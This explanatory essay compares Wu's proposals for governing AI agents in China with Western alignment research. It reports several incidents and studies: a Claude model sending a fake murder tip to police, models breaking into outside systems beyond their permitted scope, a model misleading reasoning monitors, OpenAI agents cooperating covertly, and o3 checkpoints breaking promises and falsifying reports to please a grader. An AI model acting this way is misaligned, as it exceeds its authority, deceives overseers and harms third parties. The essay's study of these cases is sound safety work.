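A log is also useful only if someone examines it. Claude submitted the police tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. The police also had the tip in their records, marked as spam. They criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). One of the four cybersecurity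 incidents dates from January 2026, but Anthropic identified it only in August.

Nobody can read such records unaided. For its wider search, Anthropic used an automatic filter to cut 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, then had Claude review those. But AI reviewers can be misled. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation persuaded them too. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

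This matters for Wu's wish to record the decision-making process. A model's account of its reasons is useful evidence, but it may be wrong or self-serving, and Anthropic regretted relying on such accounts in its early statements. The payments made, files changed and messages sent are firmer evidence. In November Wu put more weight on timing, telling Cui that he wanted checks before an agent acts, an audit of its behaviour while it acts, and tracing and evidence collection afterwards. An audit during the task could stop the hotel payment, while a later one can only help the traveller claim a refund.

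Complete records create a privacy risk that Wu does not discuss. The log of one trip may contain an identity number, card details and a week of calendar entries, all of which would attract a thief. The operator can reduce the risk by masking such details and deleting old entries, but this makes later investigations harder.

### Authority widened gradually

Wu proposes starting an agent on simple, low-risk tasks and giving it more authority as trust grows. For the first month, the traveller might let it only search, then let it buy train tickets, and later let it book whole trips.

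Statistics limit how much trust a clean record justifies. After n independent successes with no failure, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. A hundred perfect bookings are therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, the agent would need about 3,000 perfect bookings under unchanged conditions.

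Tests seldom cover the unusual conditions in which an agent might misbehave. For example, testing an agent on a hundred bookings in fine weather reveals little about what it will do when a storm cancels every train and the only way to arrive on time is to exceed the budget. Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models gave no warning of such severe misbehaviour. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

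Wu also told Cui that agents learn and change over time, unlike traditional apps with fairly fixed functions, so a track record from last year may belong to an effectively different system. Experts at the Shanghai forum that Guan covered concluded that a single test before launch is no longer enough.

Granting agents authority gradually is still better than granting it all on the first day, because early mistakes will do little harm. It would work better if developers tested agents on impossible tasks as well as easy ones, and reduced the agents' authority after a major update. Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. In one of the four incidents, the model broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. A travel agent should be able to report that no trip fits the budget and have that count as a proper result.

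### Protocols, boundaries and consent

For agents that work together, Wu recommends common communication protocols and interface standards. The traveller's, railway's and hotel's agents could then agree on what "Friday" means, whether a room is only on hold and when a payment is final. Such standards would prevent many accidental conflicts, but they would not settle conflicts of interest, since the hotel benefits from a higher price and the traveller from a lower one. An agent could also follow the standards and still send false information. Verified identities help here because the traveller would know whom to pursue.

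Protocols also do not protect against faults that agents share. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) warns that many agents in one organisation may run on the same model and so have the same weaknesses. If one agent accepts a false cancellation notice, the agent assigned to check its work may accept it too.

Wu also wants regulations that define the limits of permission and improve how users consent to the use of their data. For consent to be meaningful in the Shanghai case, the request should specify the data, the recipient and the purpose, such as sending the traveller's identity number to the railway to buy a particular ticket. A single button marked "allow access to personal information" would be quicker, but few travellers could say what they had agreed to.

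### Plans for people to approve

Wu's last safeguard is for users to have agents propose plans instead of carrying them out, and to make the final decision themselves. For a trip, the agent would present a train, a hotel and a total price, and buy nothing until the user agreed.

People tire of approving requests. If the agent in the earlier example asked permission at each of its 30 steps and was right 98 per cent of the time, the traveller would see about 49 sound requests for every bad one and would probably stop reading them long before a bad one appeared. Step-by-step approval is also impractical for longer tasks, such as the runs in the four Anthropic incidents, each of which involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model.

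Wu's version avoids much of this, because approving one plan takes less attention than approving 30 steps. The agent must then keep to the plan. If the traveller approves a room at 600 yuan and the price rises to 900, ordinary software should compare the two figures and stop the payment. The agent should also ask again before any step it cannot undo, such as buying a non-refundable ticket. An inattentive traveller may still approve a bad plan, so the spending limit should stay in place after approval.

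### AI for network defence

In his earlier speeches, Wu proposed safeguards for networks more than for agents. In 2019 he recommended using big data and AI together to detect attacks, and in 2023 he urged security companies to offer protection as a cloud service. He combined these ideas at the Internet Security Conference in summer 2026, which Lai Qichun and Huang Xin (2026) covered in *Building a Security Defence Line for the Development of Agents*.

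Wu argued there that attacking agents can plan a route into a network, divide the work among themselves and learn from each attempt, and that defenders who respond to incidents one at a time will always be slightly behind. He called for "active immunity", meaning AI-assisted security that predicts, blocks, detects and responds to attacks and then restores the system. Security companies would run this as a service, reviewing agents during development, monitoring them in use and reassessing them after each update. In November he also proposed a shared platform for monitoring threats to agents.

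The case for speed is strong, because a person reading alerts cannot keep pace with automated attacks. At the same conference, Zhou Hongyi of 360 estimated that AI had made finding software flaws a hundred times faster, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Zhou sells security products, but the argument does not depend on his exact figures.

Automatic defence makes mistakes at the same speed. The Chinese virus detector described earlier wrongly flagged only 0.009 per cent of harmless files, an excellent rate, but on a network that handles ten million files a day it would mean about 900 false alarms. If one of them cut off the railway's payment system, the Shanghai traveller would be stranded without any attack. A defensive agent also needs wide access to the network, which makes it an attractive target for hackers, so Wu's rules on permissions and records should apply to it as well. It could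 safely quarantine a suspicious file by itself, since staff can restore the file, but let a person decide whether to shut down a payment system.

### What China adopted in 2026

Chinese authorities and industry bodies have taken up most of these ideas, although there is no evidence that they got them from Wu, and some of the work began before his interview. Ma Aiping, in *Eight National Standards on Agent Interconnection Released*, traces the work on common protocols to an initiative that more than 80 organisations launched at the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The resulting documents, which are technical guidance rather than mandatory standards, cover agents' identities and how agents describe and find one another, interact and use tools.

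In April 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China issued a guide to OpenClaw and similar systems. OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent framework that can run commands and open files on a user's computer. The guide's three principles are trustworthy operation, controllable permissions and traceable risks, and the last two match Wu's permission system and audit record.

The main government text followed on 8 May, when the Cyberspace Administration of China and two economic ministries issued implementation opinions on agents, as Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) announced. The administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) names privacy leakage, unauthorised actions and loss of control over behaviour as the risks, which is close to Wu's list. The opinions, in a translation edited by Sinocism,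 a newsletter on China, promote a national protocol for connecting agents and tools that can detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. They also call for easy applications to be developed before difficult ones. This resembles Wu's proposal to give agents authority gradually, but it concerns which uses of agents to develop first, not how much power to give a particular agent.

The government also wants agents to spread quickly. In August 2025, the State Council set a target, repeated in the Q&A, of more than 70 per cent adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027. Companies trying to meet this target will have little reason to spend months testing each agent on small tasks before trusting it with larger ones.

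In July, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued more detailed security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (2026) used them in August to draw up a checklist, which advises users to install agents only from official sources and to choose ones with built-in safeguards. The committee also published a draft on the security of interactions between agents and took comments until 12 August, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026).

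In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched the self-discipline pact that Cui described. It provides for risk assessment, monitoring and an emergency cut-off for agents that behave abnormally. The pact is voluntary, and an official of the government research institute that helped launch it acknowledged that connections between different companies' agents are still in technical trials. Binding requirements are more likely to come from the May opinions, which support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, the media and public security.

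## How does Wu's view compare with Western AI safety thinking?

Wu and Western alignment researchers worry about many of the same failures but look for different causes. Wu traces an agent's misconduct to faults that engineers and regulators can address, such as an unclear instruction or a bad entry in its memory. Alignment researchers, who try to make an AI system's aims match what people intend, also ask whether training has given the model an aim that nobody intended. Some Western writers think much as Wu does, and several prominent Chinese scientists share the alignment researchers' concern, so the division is not between China and the West.

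| | Wu | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Where harm comes from | Faults in training, tools, memory or instructions, and hackers | The same faults, plus aims that training instils by accident |
| How far ahead they look | Agents already in use | Current models and much more capable successors |
| Preferred remedy | Regulation, permissions and records | Better training, and tests of what a model is pursuing |
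| Who should act | Regulators and the people who build or use agents | Mainly the companies that train models |

### Faults and aims

Suppose the traveller's agent books a room at 900 yuan when the limit was 600. Going by the causes Wu lists in the China Daily interview, an investigator would check whether the traveller worded the limit badly, the hotel's system returned a wrong price or the agent used an old budget from its memory. An alignment researcher would also check whether the agent understood the limit but ignored it because its training had rewarded completed bookings, in which case clearer wording might not help.

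Training can have this effect without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader (often another program) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score depends only on what the model did, whatever its reasons. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, and both behaviours earned the same score as long as the coin stayed there.

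A language model could similarly learn to please its grader instead of doing what its developers want. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of the two central cases of misaligned AI in safety research. The other is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims until it can act on them.

### An experiment on reward-seeking

Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, and OpenAI devised a way to measure this tendency. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. Telling a model what its grader would reward would have been unreliable, because a capable model may disbelieve the claim or recognise a test.

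They instead trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents showed an AI acting on these preferences, because the copies might have imitated it.

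Each copy then promised a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and afterward received a coding task that it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
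| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise less often in the second condition, whereas it would have done so more often if it had been following the leadership. In one transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership regarded a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. The researchers found the same pattern in a second task, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences.

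The honesty tests extended a method that the researchers first applied to harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the grader's influence on style, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew across four stages of training. The balance changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users, the leadership and a fictional European law, which makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

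The method also detected two models that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat on coding tests. The one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

These results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the figures do not show how often a released product would break a promise. The method also gave an unexpected result for one of the three models built to check it, which was trained to please users but still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The measurement can't distinguish a model that treats approval as its goal from one that seeks approval to protect some other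 goal. The experiment is good evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, but not evidence of a hidden plan.

Some of Wu's safeguards would also work against a reward-seeker. If ordinary software had locked the editing tool, the model could not have used it, whatever its reasons. Wu's proposal to widen an agent's authority gradually is more vulnerable, because it assumes that good behaviour during a trial period predicts good behaviour later. A reward-seeker may behave well only while it expects a grader to check its work.

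Reading a log of the agent's written reasoning might not reveal the problem either. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about grading. They want AI companies to audit models for reward-seeking throughout training. Only a company that trains models can do this directly, whereas a regulator or business customer can impose most of Wu's controls.

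### What the International AI Safety Report covers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the broadest overview of AI risks, divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Most of Wu's concerns belong to the first two categories. A hacker taking over an agent is malicious use, while fabricated output and agent errors that take effect before anyone can intervene are malfunctions.

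Bengio and colleagues also class loss of control as a malfunction. They use the term only for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, which is much more serious than an agent that overspends. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause such a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

Their evidence predates December 2025, so it excludes the 2026 break-ins by Claude and OpenAI models. Those break-ins did not amount to loss of control in this sense, but they make the judgement less reassuring. The incidents also complicate Wu's account of agents working together. He worries that agents will make conflicting decisions, whereas Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, describe OpenAI agents that cooperated covertly before the attack on Hugging Face.

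The third category, systemic risk, includes AI's effects on people's ability to think and decide for themselves. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Wu wants people to keep the final decision, but this finding suggests that they may give it up to avoid the effort, even when no AI is trying to take it.

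Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped privacy, one of Wu's main concerns, along with bias and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. They meant the new edition to complement other assessments that deal with such matters, including the work of a United Nations scientific panel.

### A Western view closer to Wu's

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University are the best-known Western critics of the idea that AI is a threat unlike any other. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. They analyse accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and recommend resilience, the ability to absorb shocks, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence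 incoherent. According to Aalborg University's summary of the essay for students, AI's effects will unfold over decades and existing institutions are sufficient to keep people in control.

The permissions and audits Wu proposes fit this outlook well, because engineers and regulators already use such tools for other technologies. His tone differs, however. In the English text of the interview, he calls agents "new collaborative partners for humans" and more than tools, while Narayanan and Kapoor warn that treating AI as humanlike leads to the wrong remedies. But one translated phrase is weak evidence of a real disagreement.

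The evidence on gradual change is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that AI has spread faster in the United States than the personal computer or the internet did, and that the share of American workers using it rose from 30 per cent in December 2024 to 46 per cent by mid-2025. But they also cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect on overall employment. People can evidently adopt a tool quickly while the economy changes slowly.

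Reward-seeking poses a different problem for the "normal technology" view, because ordinary institutions depend heavily on inspection. Regulators have dealt with rigged products before. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that reduced diesel cars' emissions during official tests, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. But training might produce similar behaviour in a model without anyone at the AI company knowing, and a capable model may be harder than a car to test without it detecting the test.

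### Chinese scientists on loss of control

Less than three weeks before Wu's interview appeared, the same newspaper interviewed Zeng Yi, then a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who was much more alarmed. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng argues that even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe. He expects the current method of training models on human feedback to fail for a superintelligence, and hopes that such a system could develop its own empathy and altruism. He would rather slow down than race into an irreversible danger.

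Zeng sounded more relaxed about existing AI at the World Internet Conference in November. Guangming Online's *Voices from Wuzhen* (2026) quotes him as saying that research has shown a model can be made highly safe with no real loss of problem-solving ability. He wants governments to provide safety as a public service by alerting companies to hidden dangers, and he wants countries to notify one another of serious incidents. This is compatible with his February position because that concerned superintelligence, but the trade-off between safety and ability would probably be harder for a system that nobody yet knows how to align.

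According to GMT8 Press' *Yao Qizhi* (2025), Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi), a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, also warned the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that people might find it difficult to control AI more intelligent than they are. He said that AI security, unlike traditional algorithm design, has no theoretical guarantee.

Yao has acted on this concern with Western scientists. He, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin launched the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023, and all four took part in the London meeting in April 2026. The statement signed there, which the Tsinghua institute published in full, deals mostly with misuse. The signatories expected groups with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on legally binding capability thresholds that would trigger testing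 and delayed release. They mentioned loss of control only briefly, as one of the broader risks.

Gong Ke, a scientist and former president of Nankai University, instead stresses that failing to develop AI is the greatest insecurity, according to *A Conversation with Gong Ke*, Xu Luyi's (2026) interview for the business news site Caixin. (The Chinese word is the negative of *anquan*, so "the greatest danger" would also be a fair translation.) Gong says people should not demand absolute safety and stand still. He favours governance that adapts quickly, ethical rules built into engineering design, and monitoring throughout a model's life.

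His practical advice is close to Wu's. His argument about development is persuasive for AI that defends hospitals and power grids, since attackers will use AI whether or not defenders do. It is less persuasive as a case for building superintelligence quickly, because the development itself may create the danger.

China's official AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, also includes preventing loss of control among its principles. In practice, Chinese risk assessment may still concentrate on more familiar problems. Jia and colleagues, including Fang Binxing, classified 523 cases from 2021 to 2024 and found that 255 arose within the model and 268 were caused deliberately by outsiders. The internal group covers hallucination, bias, poor transparency about a model's limits, and privacy, with no separate category for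 unintended aims. Jia and colleagues leave catastrophic risks to specialists, partly because they consider current models' behaviour predictable and their environments controlled, a view that is harder to maintain after the incidents of 2026.

### Are the criticisms fair?

Wu addresses some dangers that arise from the model itself. He names model training as a possible cause of overstepping and says that agents can form flawed reasoning. An alignment researcher could still object that the published excerpts do not discuss unintended aims, though this does not show that he rejects the concern. The omission would matter most to a company that trained its own models and treated his list as complete, because it would have access controls and logs but no test of what its training had produced. A railway that rents a model from a supplier could not run such a test anyway, and would get more immediate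 use from Wu's advice.

The opposite complaint, that alignment researchers neglect people whom AI is already harming, has some merit. Zeng says that developers can deal effectively with privacy leaks and disinformation through repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation, which seems optimistic given how deepfake fraud works. The fraudsters in Baotou had software that did what they wanted, so aligning it more closely with its users' wishes would not have prevented the fraud. A reviewer of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on Jotwell, a site for legal scholarship, notes that even their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

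But the complaint is out of date as a description of the whole field. Bengio and colleagues cover scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images, and the scientists in London devoted most of their statement to attacks they expected within a year. Research on unintended aims also applies to the present, since an office agent that breaks a promise to finish a task can do harm long before anyone builds a superintelligence.
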